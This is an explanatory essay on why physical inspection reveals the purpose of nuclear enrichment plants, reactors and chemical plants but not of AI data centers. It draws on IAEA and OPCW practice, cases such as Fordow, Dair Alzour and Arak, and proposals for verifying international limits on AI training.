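# Why physical inspection reveals a facility's purpose in nuclear and chemical plants but not in data centers

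## What inspectors try to establish about nuclear plants, chemical plants and data centers

On-site inspection is one of the main ways governments check that other governments keep agreements about dangerous technology. Inspectors visit a facility, look at its equipment, measure or sample what it handles, and compare their findings with what the owner has told them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this routinely for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemicals. Researchers now propose inspecting data centers too, because the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are produced in large data centers, and any international limit on such models would need a way to check compliance. Inspectors can learn a good deal about what a nuclear or chemical plant is for from its equipment, piping and residues, but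 a data center's use depends on its software, which they cannot see by walking around.

In a uranium enrichment hall, the inspector sees rows of tall, narrow centrifuges. Pipes join them into cascades, in which each stage enriches the uranium a little further. Steel cylinders at the ends of the piping hold the uranium gas. Such a hall has few uses besides enrichment. It is harder to tell by eye whether it produces reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can find out by analyzing the gas and the dust on the surfaces.

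A chemical plant is more ambiguous. It has vessels, pumps, pipes, storage tanks and waste treatment equipment, and a pesticide maker may use much the same vessels as a maker of nerve agents. But an inspector can take a sample of what the vessels contain.

The accelerator hall of an AI data center contains rows of metal cabinets, thick bundles of cable, and fans or coolant pipes. An inspector can count the cabinets, but the same equipment can be used to train an AI model today, answer questions from the public tonight and simulate the weather tomorrow without any rewiring.

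Nuclear plants, chemical plants and data centers are all dual use, meaning they can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. They differ in their physical signatures, which are the features of equipment, layout, material or emissions that show what a facility is doing, has done or is built to do.

### Inside a data center

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. In one built for AI, accelerators do most of the computing. These are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, designed for the arithmetic that AI models require. Technicians mount them in racks, the cabinets that an inspector sees. One common type of rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of a hundred American homes. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so cooling equipment takes up much of the site. The interconnect,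 the network links between accelerators, has two parts. A back-end network joins the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem, and a front-end network connects them to storage and users.

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights. The software runs the model on an example, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is computation that runs an existing model to produce outputs without changing the weights.

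Reinforcement learning is a form of training, since it changes the model's weights, but it includes a great deal of inference. The model attempts a task, a grading program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the hardware's time goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as serving users. Any rule that separates training from inference has to account for this overlap.

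Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the usual reasoning for rules that single out large training runs. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when someone may already have misused or stolen it. So they use the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy. Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations) as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny in 2024. Only a few companies could afford runs of that size, perhaps once or twice a year each, so the rule would not affect anyone else. Belfield also concedes that the approach loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or widely distributed training weaken the link between computation and capability.

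The arithmetic of such a threshold explains part of the inspector's problem. The total computation of a run is

C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of accelerators, s the speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the job achieves, and t the running time. Take 30,000 chips rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and let the job achieve 40% of it. They reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 96 days. A third as many chips get there in about 290 days. A visitor can establish N by counting and s by reading the model numbers. The other two quantities belong to the job and not to the building, and so does the fact that the operations were training in the first place.

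### Three questions about purpose

When people ask what a facility is for, they may want to know what it is doing now, what it has done, or what it could do after a change. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

A facility's current activity can mislead inspectors even when the equipment is exactly what its owner says. In one example of misuse from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an operator produces plutonium by putting undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiating them and taking them out. The reactor may be doing its declared job throughout. An operator can hide undeclared work in a data center in the same way, with much less physical handling, because one group of racks can train a model while others nearby serve customers.

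Inspectors can detect past activity much more easily at nuclear and chemical plants than at data centers, because nuclear and chemical materials leave residues. A training run leaves no physical residue on the hardware and produces only a file, which the operator can copy to another building and then delete. The accelerators are then ready for the next job. Reliable records of past work exist only if software or staff made them and nobody has altered them since.

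A facility's potential uses depend on how long it would take to change the facility and whether anyone would notice. An operator who wants bomb-grade uranium from a civilian enrichment plant, or a banned agent from an ordinary chemical plant, has to make a physical change to the feed, piping, vessels or stock of raw materials. In a data center, the operator may only need to start a different program.

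### Safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The IAEA uses safeguards to verify that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use. Most safeguards are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not have to accept safeguards, but each has voluntarily listed eligible civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses where to apply safeguards from that list.

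In a state with a comprehensive agreement, IAEA inspectors try to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The glossary's definition of diversion covers the removal of material from peaceful activities to make weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find a bomb workshop or prove what anyone intended. They mainly verify the accounts of nuclear material by making their own measurements, with containment and surveillance as a complement, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,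 shared responsibility* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the OPCW is its inspectorate. The convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. To make this definition workable, the convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents with little use outside weapons, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Member states also declare plants that produce more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes a year of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

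According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, states must report each year's activities within 90 days of its end, and planned activities 60 or 90 days before the new year begins, depending on which schedule the chemicals fall under. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 annually before the pandemic. With so few inspections, it relies heavily on states' declarations to choose which sites to visit.

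### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is a state's or operator's formal statement of what a facility is, contains and does. To check that it is correct, inspectors visit the places it lists and confirm the entries. It is much harder to check that the declaration is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from it.

Rockwood, who worked on the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA for 28 years, recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for two decades inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. They looked for undeclared production at those facilities, but not for nuclear material elsewhere in the country. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach. Over the next two years, the agency's member states reaffirmed that it had the right and the duty to verify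 that states' declarations were complete. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors broader access to information and locations.

Rockwood quotes Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceding that no safeguards system can give absolute assurance that a state has no undeclared activities. Inspectors can look for signs of such activities and, if a serious search finds none, conclude with fair confidence that there are none. They did so in Iraq in 2003, and they were right. How much remaining doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in the 1963 test-ban talks Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven, and that neither number came from a technical expert. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive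 inspection.

Chemical inspectors have the same trouble. After visiting both declared and suspected sites in Syria, the OPCW (2025) concluded that the previous authorities had continuously tried, without success, to mislead it about the extent of their program. Inspectors also need access to the sites to gather physical evidence. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and had since carried out only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

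Inspectors face the problem of completeness twice with data centers, because a state might hide an entire data center, or declare it and hide some of the work that runs in it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise divides possible violations into unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Satellite images, heat, power use and customs records can help inspectors find hidden data centers. The paper lists inspections as a method for detecting hidden training runs, with the important caveat that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs. Without those logs, inspectors who visit can confirm that the data center exists but have to take the operator's word for its workload, the computing job that the hardware is running at a given time.

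### No inspectorate for data centers

As of early December 2026, no international regime inspects data centers for their workloads, though there are many proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Daley examines a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The proposals focus on data centers partly because they are large and don't move. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

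According to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, the tools for checking workloads are not ready. He thinks that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch the data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the owners switch them on again. If he is right, inspectors can confirm that a hall is idle far more easily than they can confirm that a busy hall is doing only permitted work.

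These proposals draw on two kinds of nuclear precedent, which writers on AI tend to confuse. Panda and McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, distinguish them in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). The IAEA does intra-state verification, which determines whether a country's civilian nuclear program really is civilian. Arms control treaties involve inter-state verification, in which the parties check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, such as a cap on weapons or a ban on tests. These checks can be very intrusive or entirely remote.

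An arms control inspector enforcing a ban on a type of missile only has to find the missile, whereas a safeguards inspector has to judge what something is used for. *If you can't trust, then verify* (2026) describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. For AI, the essay proposes a deal in which each side may use its racks for "A and B, but not C and D". This would be a deal between rivals, as in arms control, but checking it would require a judgment about use, as in safeguards. The two countries most likely to make such a deal, the United States and China, are also nuclear-weapon states that never had to accept comprehensive safeguards on their own territory. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been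 political more than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about how much the difference between the halls matters. There are four main views:

- The difference is fundamental, because AI is a general-purpose technology whose use does not show in its equipment; AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy as a basis for policy on similar grounds.
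- The difference is overstated, because nuclear and chemical inspectors never relied on equipment alone and have always needed declarations, accounts and samples as well.
- The difference matters little if rules cap quantity, because inspectors can count chips and measure power without knowing what the chips are computing.
- Instruments or altered hardware can close the gap, for instance with the cryptographic techniques that Lawfare describes, by which one party proves that it ran a stated computation without revealing its data.

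## How enrichment plants and reactors show what they are built to make

Nuclear plants are the best example of an inspected facility whose purpose is visible. A state that wants material for a bomb can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Or it can run a reactor that turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both methods need large, specialized equipment that hardly any other industry uses. But both also have a civilian version that uses much of the same equipment, and inspectors spend most of their effort telling the civilian version from the military one.

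### Enrichment levels and separative work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the best uranium-235 level at around 5% for most of today's power reactors, nearly 20% for some advanced reactors, and above 90% for weapons. The IAEA calls uranium low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched above that.

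Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so a centrifuge plant separates them by weight. The spinning rotor pushes the heavier molecules of uranium hexafluoride gas outward, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge separates so little, a plant connects many of them in stages to form cascades. Each stage passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the previous one. Enriched product leaves at one end, and depleted uranium, known as tails, leaves at the other.

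Engineers measure the effort in separative work. The formula, which Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, applies to single machines and to whole cascades, is

ΔU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and W are the amounts of feed, product and tails, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The value function, V, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. Separative work therefore measures how much better sorted the isotopes are after enrichment than before, regardless of the type of machine used.

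Holdren's example is one kilogram of 5% reactor fuel. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, the plant needs 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 10.75 kilograms of tails. The formula gives 2.650 + (10.75 × 5.771) − (11.75 × 4.885), or about 7.3 separative work units. Enriching natural uranium to make a kilogram at 93% takes about 202 units. But a plant that starts from 5% fuel needs only 58 more, because making the fuel already took the other 71% of the work.

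*A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an infographic from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains this lopsided result by counting atoms. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include 7 of uranium-235. The plant has to remove 860 of the others to reach 5% enrichment, another 105 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach roughly 90%. The count slightly exaggerates the imbalance, since separative work is not simply the number of atoms removed. By NTI's figures, 70% of the effort is complete at 5% enrichment and 90% at 20%. Holdren puts uranium enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran has declared, at 97% of the way to weapons grade.

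A plant that makes only reactor fuel already does most of the enrichment work needed to produce bomb-grade uranium, using machines that a bomb program could also use.

### What the piping shows

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a military enrichment plant differs from a civilian one only in how the operator connects the centrifuges. The number of stages in a row determines the enrichment level, and the number of centrifuges side by side in each stage determines how much uranium gets through.

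A fuel plant typically has many similar cascades working in parallel, all taking in natural uranium and sending their product to shared collection points. Uranium must pass through more stages to reach weapons grade. Glaser notes that nuclear-weapon states have historically added these stages by connecting cascades in series, so that each one's product feeds the next. The later cascades are smaller because less uranium is left to process at each step, and pipes connect cascades that a fuel plant would keep separate.

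The evidence is in the connections between cascades, in the valves, and at the stations where operators attach cylinders to feed gas in or draw it off. But the Federation's rule is a little too simple, because an operator could also leave every pipe in place and send the enriched product through the existing cascades again. This wastes a lot of material, but Glaser found it a credible option for an operator who already has a stock of low-enriched uranium. An inspector who looked only at the piping would see nothing wrong, but could detect this by tracking whether product cylinders go back to the feed stations and by measuring the enrichment of the gas and of any particles that escaped. Glaser concluded that civilian industry should keep its stocks of enriched uranium hexafluoride small.

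### Getting inspectors into the cascade hall

Plant owners had good reasons to keep outsiders away from this equipment. Centrifuge designs are commercial secrets, and a visitor who learned enough about them could help another country build its own centrifuges. In an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former safeguards official recalls that the operator of the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused when an inspector asked to enter. Inspectors could look around outside, but the official says they could not give any assurance from there that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

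The Hexapartite Safeguards Project grew out of that dispute. It brought together the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA and Euratom, which runs its own nuclear inspections in Europe. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found from newly released government papers that disagreements, especially over access to sensitive areas, had by then delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. The Urenco partners could barely agree among themselves, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo without them.

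The compromise of the early 1980s still shapes inspections. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls a limited number of times a year, without advance notice. They can follow an agreed route, with covers or curtains over the most sensitive equipment, as long as they can see the piping they need to check. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for the people who design and run such plants, lists what they look for:

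- feed or withdrawal points that the operator has not declared
- pipes that leave the cascade area without appearing in any document
- changes to the declared piping, including extra valves

Inspectors can recognize a change because they already know what the hall should look like. A state has to send the IAEA a provisional design once it decides to build a plant, and inspectors may visit before anyone has poured the concrete. Later they walk through the plant with the drawings, checking that the two match and looking for anything the drawings leave out. According to the guide, this is harder in a plant with flexible piping. Operators like the flexibility, but it means inspectors have more configurations to rule out.

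Most routine inspection work is accounting. Inspectors weigh cylinders, measure the radiation coming through their walls, and send gas samples to a laboratory. They try to have every shipment and receipt available for checking, and they check at least a fifth of the flow, chosen at random. At some plants, the operator records each cylinder in an electronic "mailbox" soon after filling or disconnecting it, and cannot change the entry later. The cylinder then stays in place for a set time in case inspectors select it. The operator would therefore have to falsify an entry before knowing whether inspectors will check it.

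Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a cylinder or an access panel, and cameras record what moves. If this record is unbroken, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit, but a gap is very hard to fill later. In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove the cameras and monitors it had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. By the following February, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the agency could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made, even if Iran returned to full cooperation. Particle analysis would not have filled the gap, because a newly built centrifuge has never held uranium.

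### Environmental sampling

Since 1996, inspectors have also swiped surfaces in enrichment plants with small cloths and sent the cloths away for analysis, a method called environmental sampling. No plant is perfectly sealed, so when an operator changes a cylinder, a little gas can escape, react with moisture in the air and settle as tiny particles. Each particle keeps the isotope mix of the gas, so one particle from a batch of highly enriched uranium stands out even among thousands from ordinary reactor fuel.

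Laboratory instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, according to the IAEA. The head of its environmental laboratory compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where some dust remains however much you clean. Wiping surfaces to collect these traces dates from the 1990s, when inspectors reached an Iraqi nuclear site too badly bombed for ordinary sampling. They wiped the debris with cotton towels and found uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, the IAEA says.

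Nuclear Engineering International describes environmental sampling as very accurate but slower and less cost-effective than other methods, since inspectors have to send the swipes to a laboratory in Austria under a documented chain of custody. Inspectors can also learn little from a swipe about the quantity of material, because a brief accident and a long secret production run might leave similar particles on the same valve.

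### Fordow in early 2023

Inspectors used nearly all of these methods within a few weeks at Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. In November 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would connect two cascades there, each with 166 advanced centrifuges, and use them to enrich uranium from 5% to as much as 60%. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement on November 22 and then began visiting more often. One of the two cascades had modified pipework that made its operation easier to change.

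On January 16, 2023, inspectors made an unannounced visit. Later that day, by Iran's account, the operator changed the way the two cascades were connected. Inspectors discovered this on another unannounced visit five days later, according to the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023). The plant was still using the same centrifuges to turn 5% uranium into what Iran declared as 60% uranium, but the final product now came out of the cascade with the modified pipework instead of the other one. The agency wrote to Iran that it should have declared the change before making it.

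On January 22, inspectors took swipe samples at the point where the operator samples the product. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. Iran replied on February 20 that enrichment might have fluctuated unintentionally when it started 60% production in November, or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible. Glaser's simulations of an older type of centrifuge show that the output's enrichment rises when the feed flow drops.

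Inspectors could not tell from the particles alone whether Iran had been collecting such material. On February 26 they sampled the cylinder that had received all of the plant's highly enriched product since November, and found that its contents were still enriched to no more than 60%. The agency also compared Iran's operating data with its own measurements. In its next quarterly report, the IAEA (2023) wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had seen no sign that anyone was accumulating uranium above 60%, but it was still evaluating the annual inventory check it needed to confirm that nobody had diverted any. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), an American research group, pointed out that the agency had given no details of its findings.

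The IAEA presented the episode as clear evidence that it can detect changes at Iran's plants in good time. That seems fair, but it helped that the inspectors had recently stepped up their visits, could arrive with two hours' notice or less, and had an up-to-date declaration to compare the pipes with. Even then, the physical evidence showed that the cascades had new connections and that some uranium had reached almost 84% enrichment, but not why Iran had changed the connections without saying so.

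### What a reactor's design shows

Reactors differ from one another much more visibly than centrifuge plants do. Every reactor that runs mainly on uranium makes some plutonium, because uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Inspectors want to know whether a reactor is built to make a lot of plutonium suited to weapons, and how easily the operator could remove it.

A reactor's fuel and moderator are the first clues to its purpose. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs so many neutrons that the reactors need enriched fuel. A reactor that uses graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment plant and contains more uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235 than enriched fuel does.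 According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, if a research reactor's fuel is above 90% enriched, the main danger is the fuel itself, because it is already weapons-grade and produces very little plutonium. If the fuel is natural or low-enriched uranium, the center considers the plutonium in the spent fuel the greater worry.

Burn-up, the energy that each tonne of fuel has yielded, also helps show what a reactor is for. While fuel is in a reactor, some of its plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, which make the plutonium less convenient for weapons. An operator who wants plutonium for weapons therefore takes the fuel out early, while a power company leaves it in for years because replacing fuel costs money. Inspectors can check the operator's records against the radiation from the spent fuel, which depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor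 and how long ago it came out.

How early an operator can take fuel out depends on the refuelling method. To refuel a typical water-cooled power reactor, the operator has to shut it down and remove the lid of its pressure vessel, which takes days or weeks and is hard to hide. Some other designs have machines that replace fuel while the reactor is running. Operators can remove fuel from those reactors without a shutdown to alert inspectors, so inspectors rely more on instruments that count fuel as it moves to the cooling pond.

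A reactor that generates electricity needs turbines, condensers and a connection to the grid. If all of these are missing, the operator needs another explanation for the reactor. Research is a common one, but it requires its own equipment, such as beam tubes, laboratories and shielded cells for handling radioactive samples.

None of these features is conclusive alone. Canada's CANDU power reactors use natural uranium and heavy water and can refuel while running, yet they supply electricity to millions of people. But India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Inspectors can learn more from the features in combination, and from any sign of a reprocessing plant, which is needed to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

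### Dair Alzour and Arak

The Syrian site at Dair Alzour shows how much inspectors can work out even when the reactor is gone. In September 2007, Israel bombed a large building there, in the desert near the Euphrates. The following April, American officials released photographs of the interior from before the attack and identified the building as a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium for North Korea's weapons. The site had no power lines or other equipment for supplying electricity, and the officials judged the reactor poorly suited to research. They had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, partly because they had not found a reprocessing plant.

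Syria said that the building Israel destroyed had been a non-nuclear military site. It cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building before it admitted IAEA inspectors in June 2008. The inspectors' swipe samples still contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely, given the particles' composition and shape. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The particles alone could not have supported that conclusion, since there was no sign that the reactor had ever run and left plutonium behind. The agency also relied on the building's shape and size and on a supply of cooling water suited to a reactor. In 2025 it reported that samples taken at a related location, some 17 years after the attack, also contained processed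 uranium.

At Arak, Iran was building a 40-megawatt reactor that would use natural uranium and heavy water and generate no electricity. Iran said it was for research and medical isotopes, and such a reactor can serve both purposes, but it would also have been very good at making plutonium. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal changed the reactor's design instead of trying to settle what Iran intended. The new design halved the power to 20 megawatts and replaced the natural uranium with fuel enriched to no more than 3.67%. At lower power the reactor produces fewer neutrons, and with more uranium-235 in the fuel, a smaller share of them is absorbed by uranium-238, which turns into plutonium. These changes cut the expected plutonium to a small fraction of the original amount and made the plutonium produced in normal operation less suitable for weapons.

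Inspectors could see this change. The original design depended on its calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels and heavy water. Iran removed the calandria and made it unusable before the deal took effect in January 2016. The IAEA generally treats a facility as capable of its job until its essential equipment has been removed or disabled, and the calandria was essential to this reactor. In February 2023, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had not gone back to the original design and had not made or tested natural uranium fuel for it. The existing fuel remained in monitored storage. To restore the old design, Iran would have needed a new vessel and extensive construction in a building that inspectors were visiting. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor in June 2025.

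### Why changing a plant's purpose leaves evidence

Inspectors benefit from the fact that uranium does not appear from nowhere or vanish. What goes into an enrichment plant has to come out again or stay in the pipes, and this is true both of the uranium as a whole and of the uranium-235 in it:

F = P + W and F·x<sub>F</sub> = P·x<sub>P</sub> + W·x<sub>W</sub>

The IAEA checks both balances. An operator who secretly enriches declared uranium further has to falsify the figures for it or explain where it went. An operator who uses undeclared uranium has to bring it in, connect it to the cascades and carry the product away. The balances are never exact, because every measurement has an error and some uranium sticks inside the equipment. Someone might try to exploit this by repeatedly removing very small amounts, so inspectors send some samples for slower but more precise laboratory analysis.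 A data center's output has no comparable balance to check, because copying a model's weights removes nothing from the original.

Residue makes cheating harder still. Clearing the ground at Dair Alzour did not remove the uranium particles, and the operator at Fordow had to account for a few particles that could not be explained from its records. But since the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA has had little chance to look for such evidence in Iran (IAEA, 2025).

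Inspectors can't always count on a conversion taking a long time. Rebuilding the core at Arak would probably have taken years, but the operator at Fordow changed the connections between two cascades in less than a day, presumably using pipework it had modified in advance. After such a change, a plant still has to run for a while before it has made much material, which gives inspectors some time to notice. The IAEA's guide acknowledges that some plants could turn low-enriched uranium into highly enriched uranium faster than people once assumed. This is one reason the agency has added to the Hexapartite approach, for instance with instruments that measure flow and enrichment inside the pipes. The hardest plant to safeguard is one with adaptable piping and a large stock of uranium that is already well enriched, because its operator has little physical work left to do.

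## What equipment and samples show in a chemical plant

Adaptable piping is unusual in an enrichment plant but common in much of the chemical industry. A company that makes pesticides, dyes or drug ingredients may make several products a year in one set of vessels, and some pesticides are close chemical relatives of nerve agents. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore had to define its ban by purpose rather than by type of plant, so OPCW inspectors have to judge from equipment, records and samples whether a plant's purpose is permitted.

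### A ban on purposes

Article II of the convention applies the test of purpose, type and quantity to toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them). Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The ban also covers chemicals that are on none of the three schedules. Chlorine, for example, is unscheduled and waterworks buy it by the tonne, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone releases it to poison people.

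In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that is also not on any schedule. Chemists began making it in laboratories in the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but gave up because it was too toxic. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity legally counts as a chemical weapon, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic.

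The rule bans Schedule 1 agents in artillery shells but also lets a state make small amounts of the same agents for purposes such as testing gas masks and antidotes. The state must declare the laboratory, admit inspectors and never hold more than a tonne in total.

Inspectors can check the types and quantities of chemicals at a plant but not the intent behind them, which is why the definition of a chemical weapon includes types and quantities. A few drums of a Schedule 2 chemical are unremarkable at a plant with customers for it, but a plant holding fifty tonnes without a buyer would need to explain why.

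### Specialized and standard equipment

The convention comes closest to physically describing a weapons plant in its definition of plants that have made weapons or were meant to. In the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, a chemical weapons production facility is any equipment, and the building around it, designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical or for filling weapons. The definition also covers equipment for the final stage of making other chemicals suited to weapons, if the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of them a year.

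The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, divides the equipment in such a facility into two classes. Specialized equipment means:

- the main production train, including reactors and the equipment that separates or purifies the product, plus anything else that has touched the chemical or would touch it if the plant ran
- machines for filling chemical weapons
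- anything else that someone specially designed, built or installed to run the place as a weapons plant, as distinct from a plant that meets ordinary commercial standards

For the last of these, the annex gives examples such as high-nickel alloys and other special corrosion-resistant materials, special waste treatment and air filtering, containment enclosures, safety shields and custom control panels. Standard equipment is production equipment that the chemical industry generally uses and that is not classed as specialized. It also includes the fire-fighting gear, security cameras, medical rooms and telephones found at any plant.

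These definitions contain two different tests. The first depends on how the equipment has been used, so an ordinary steel reactor becomes specialized once a nerve agent has been through it, even if the manufacturer sold identical reactors to paint companies. The second compares the equipment with what normal commercial plants have at the time, and an air filter is specialized if it goes beyond that.

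When a state wants to keep a former weapons plant for civilian work, the *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires the owner to destroy all the specialized equipment and remove any special features of the buildings, but standard equipment can stay. The converted plant may not make or use Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. Inspectors have unimpeded access for ten years, and the OPCW can continue inspections after that. In the months before March 2026, inspectors visited one converted plant in Russia and another in Iraq.

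A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. The standard is sensible but relative. The negotiators accepted that an ordinary chemical plant has some capacity to make weapons that no amount of dismantling would eliminate.

### Features that draw attention

Inspectors have fewer clues at a plant with no declared weapons past. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, discusses the possible clues in detail in its chapter *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation*. The study found no "signature equipment" for chemical agents. Countries have made them by standard processes in standard vessels, so it is almost impossible to tell what any single item is for. A trained inspector might notice a combination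 of subtle changes, especially if the design makes no engineering or economic sense for the declared product. This works best on plants bought complete from foreign suppliers, who tend to reuse recognizable layouts.

Corrosion-resistant equipment is one clue to a chemical plant's purpose. Producing chemical agents corrodes equipment, so a plant built to last might have vessels and pipes made of expensive alloys. But commercial companies also buy such equipment because it lasts longer and keeps their products pure, and a weapons program that wants only a small stockpile may do without it. In 1993, inspectors had no practical way to identify the alloy in a painted or insulated pipe without looking inside the pipe or taking a piece of it.

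Containment is more revealing, because it shows which hazards the operator is guarding against. A drug factory usually keeps its production rooms at higher air pressure than the outdoors, so that air flows outward and keeps dirt away from the product. An operator making nerve agent would want lower pressure around the final steps, so that any leak draws air in instead of letting poison out. Inspectors might also notice pumps with double or triple seals, remotely operated vessels, and unusually large air filters. None of these proves by itself that a plant makes weapons, since makers of very potent cancer drugs, for example, have good reason to protect their workers in similar ways.

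Inspectors look for more protective equipment than the declared work would need. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of Salman Pak in Iraq, where a German firm installed an air-cleaning plant for a chemical laboratory. Intelligence analysts thought the plant was too large for ten rooms of commercial research, especially in a country where pollution was rarely a concern.

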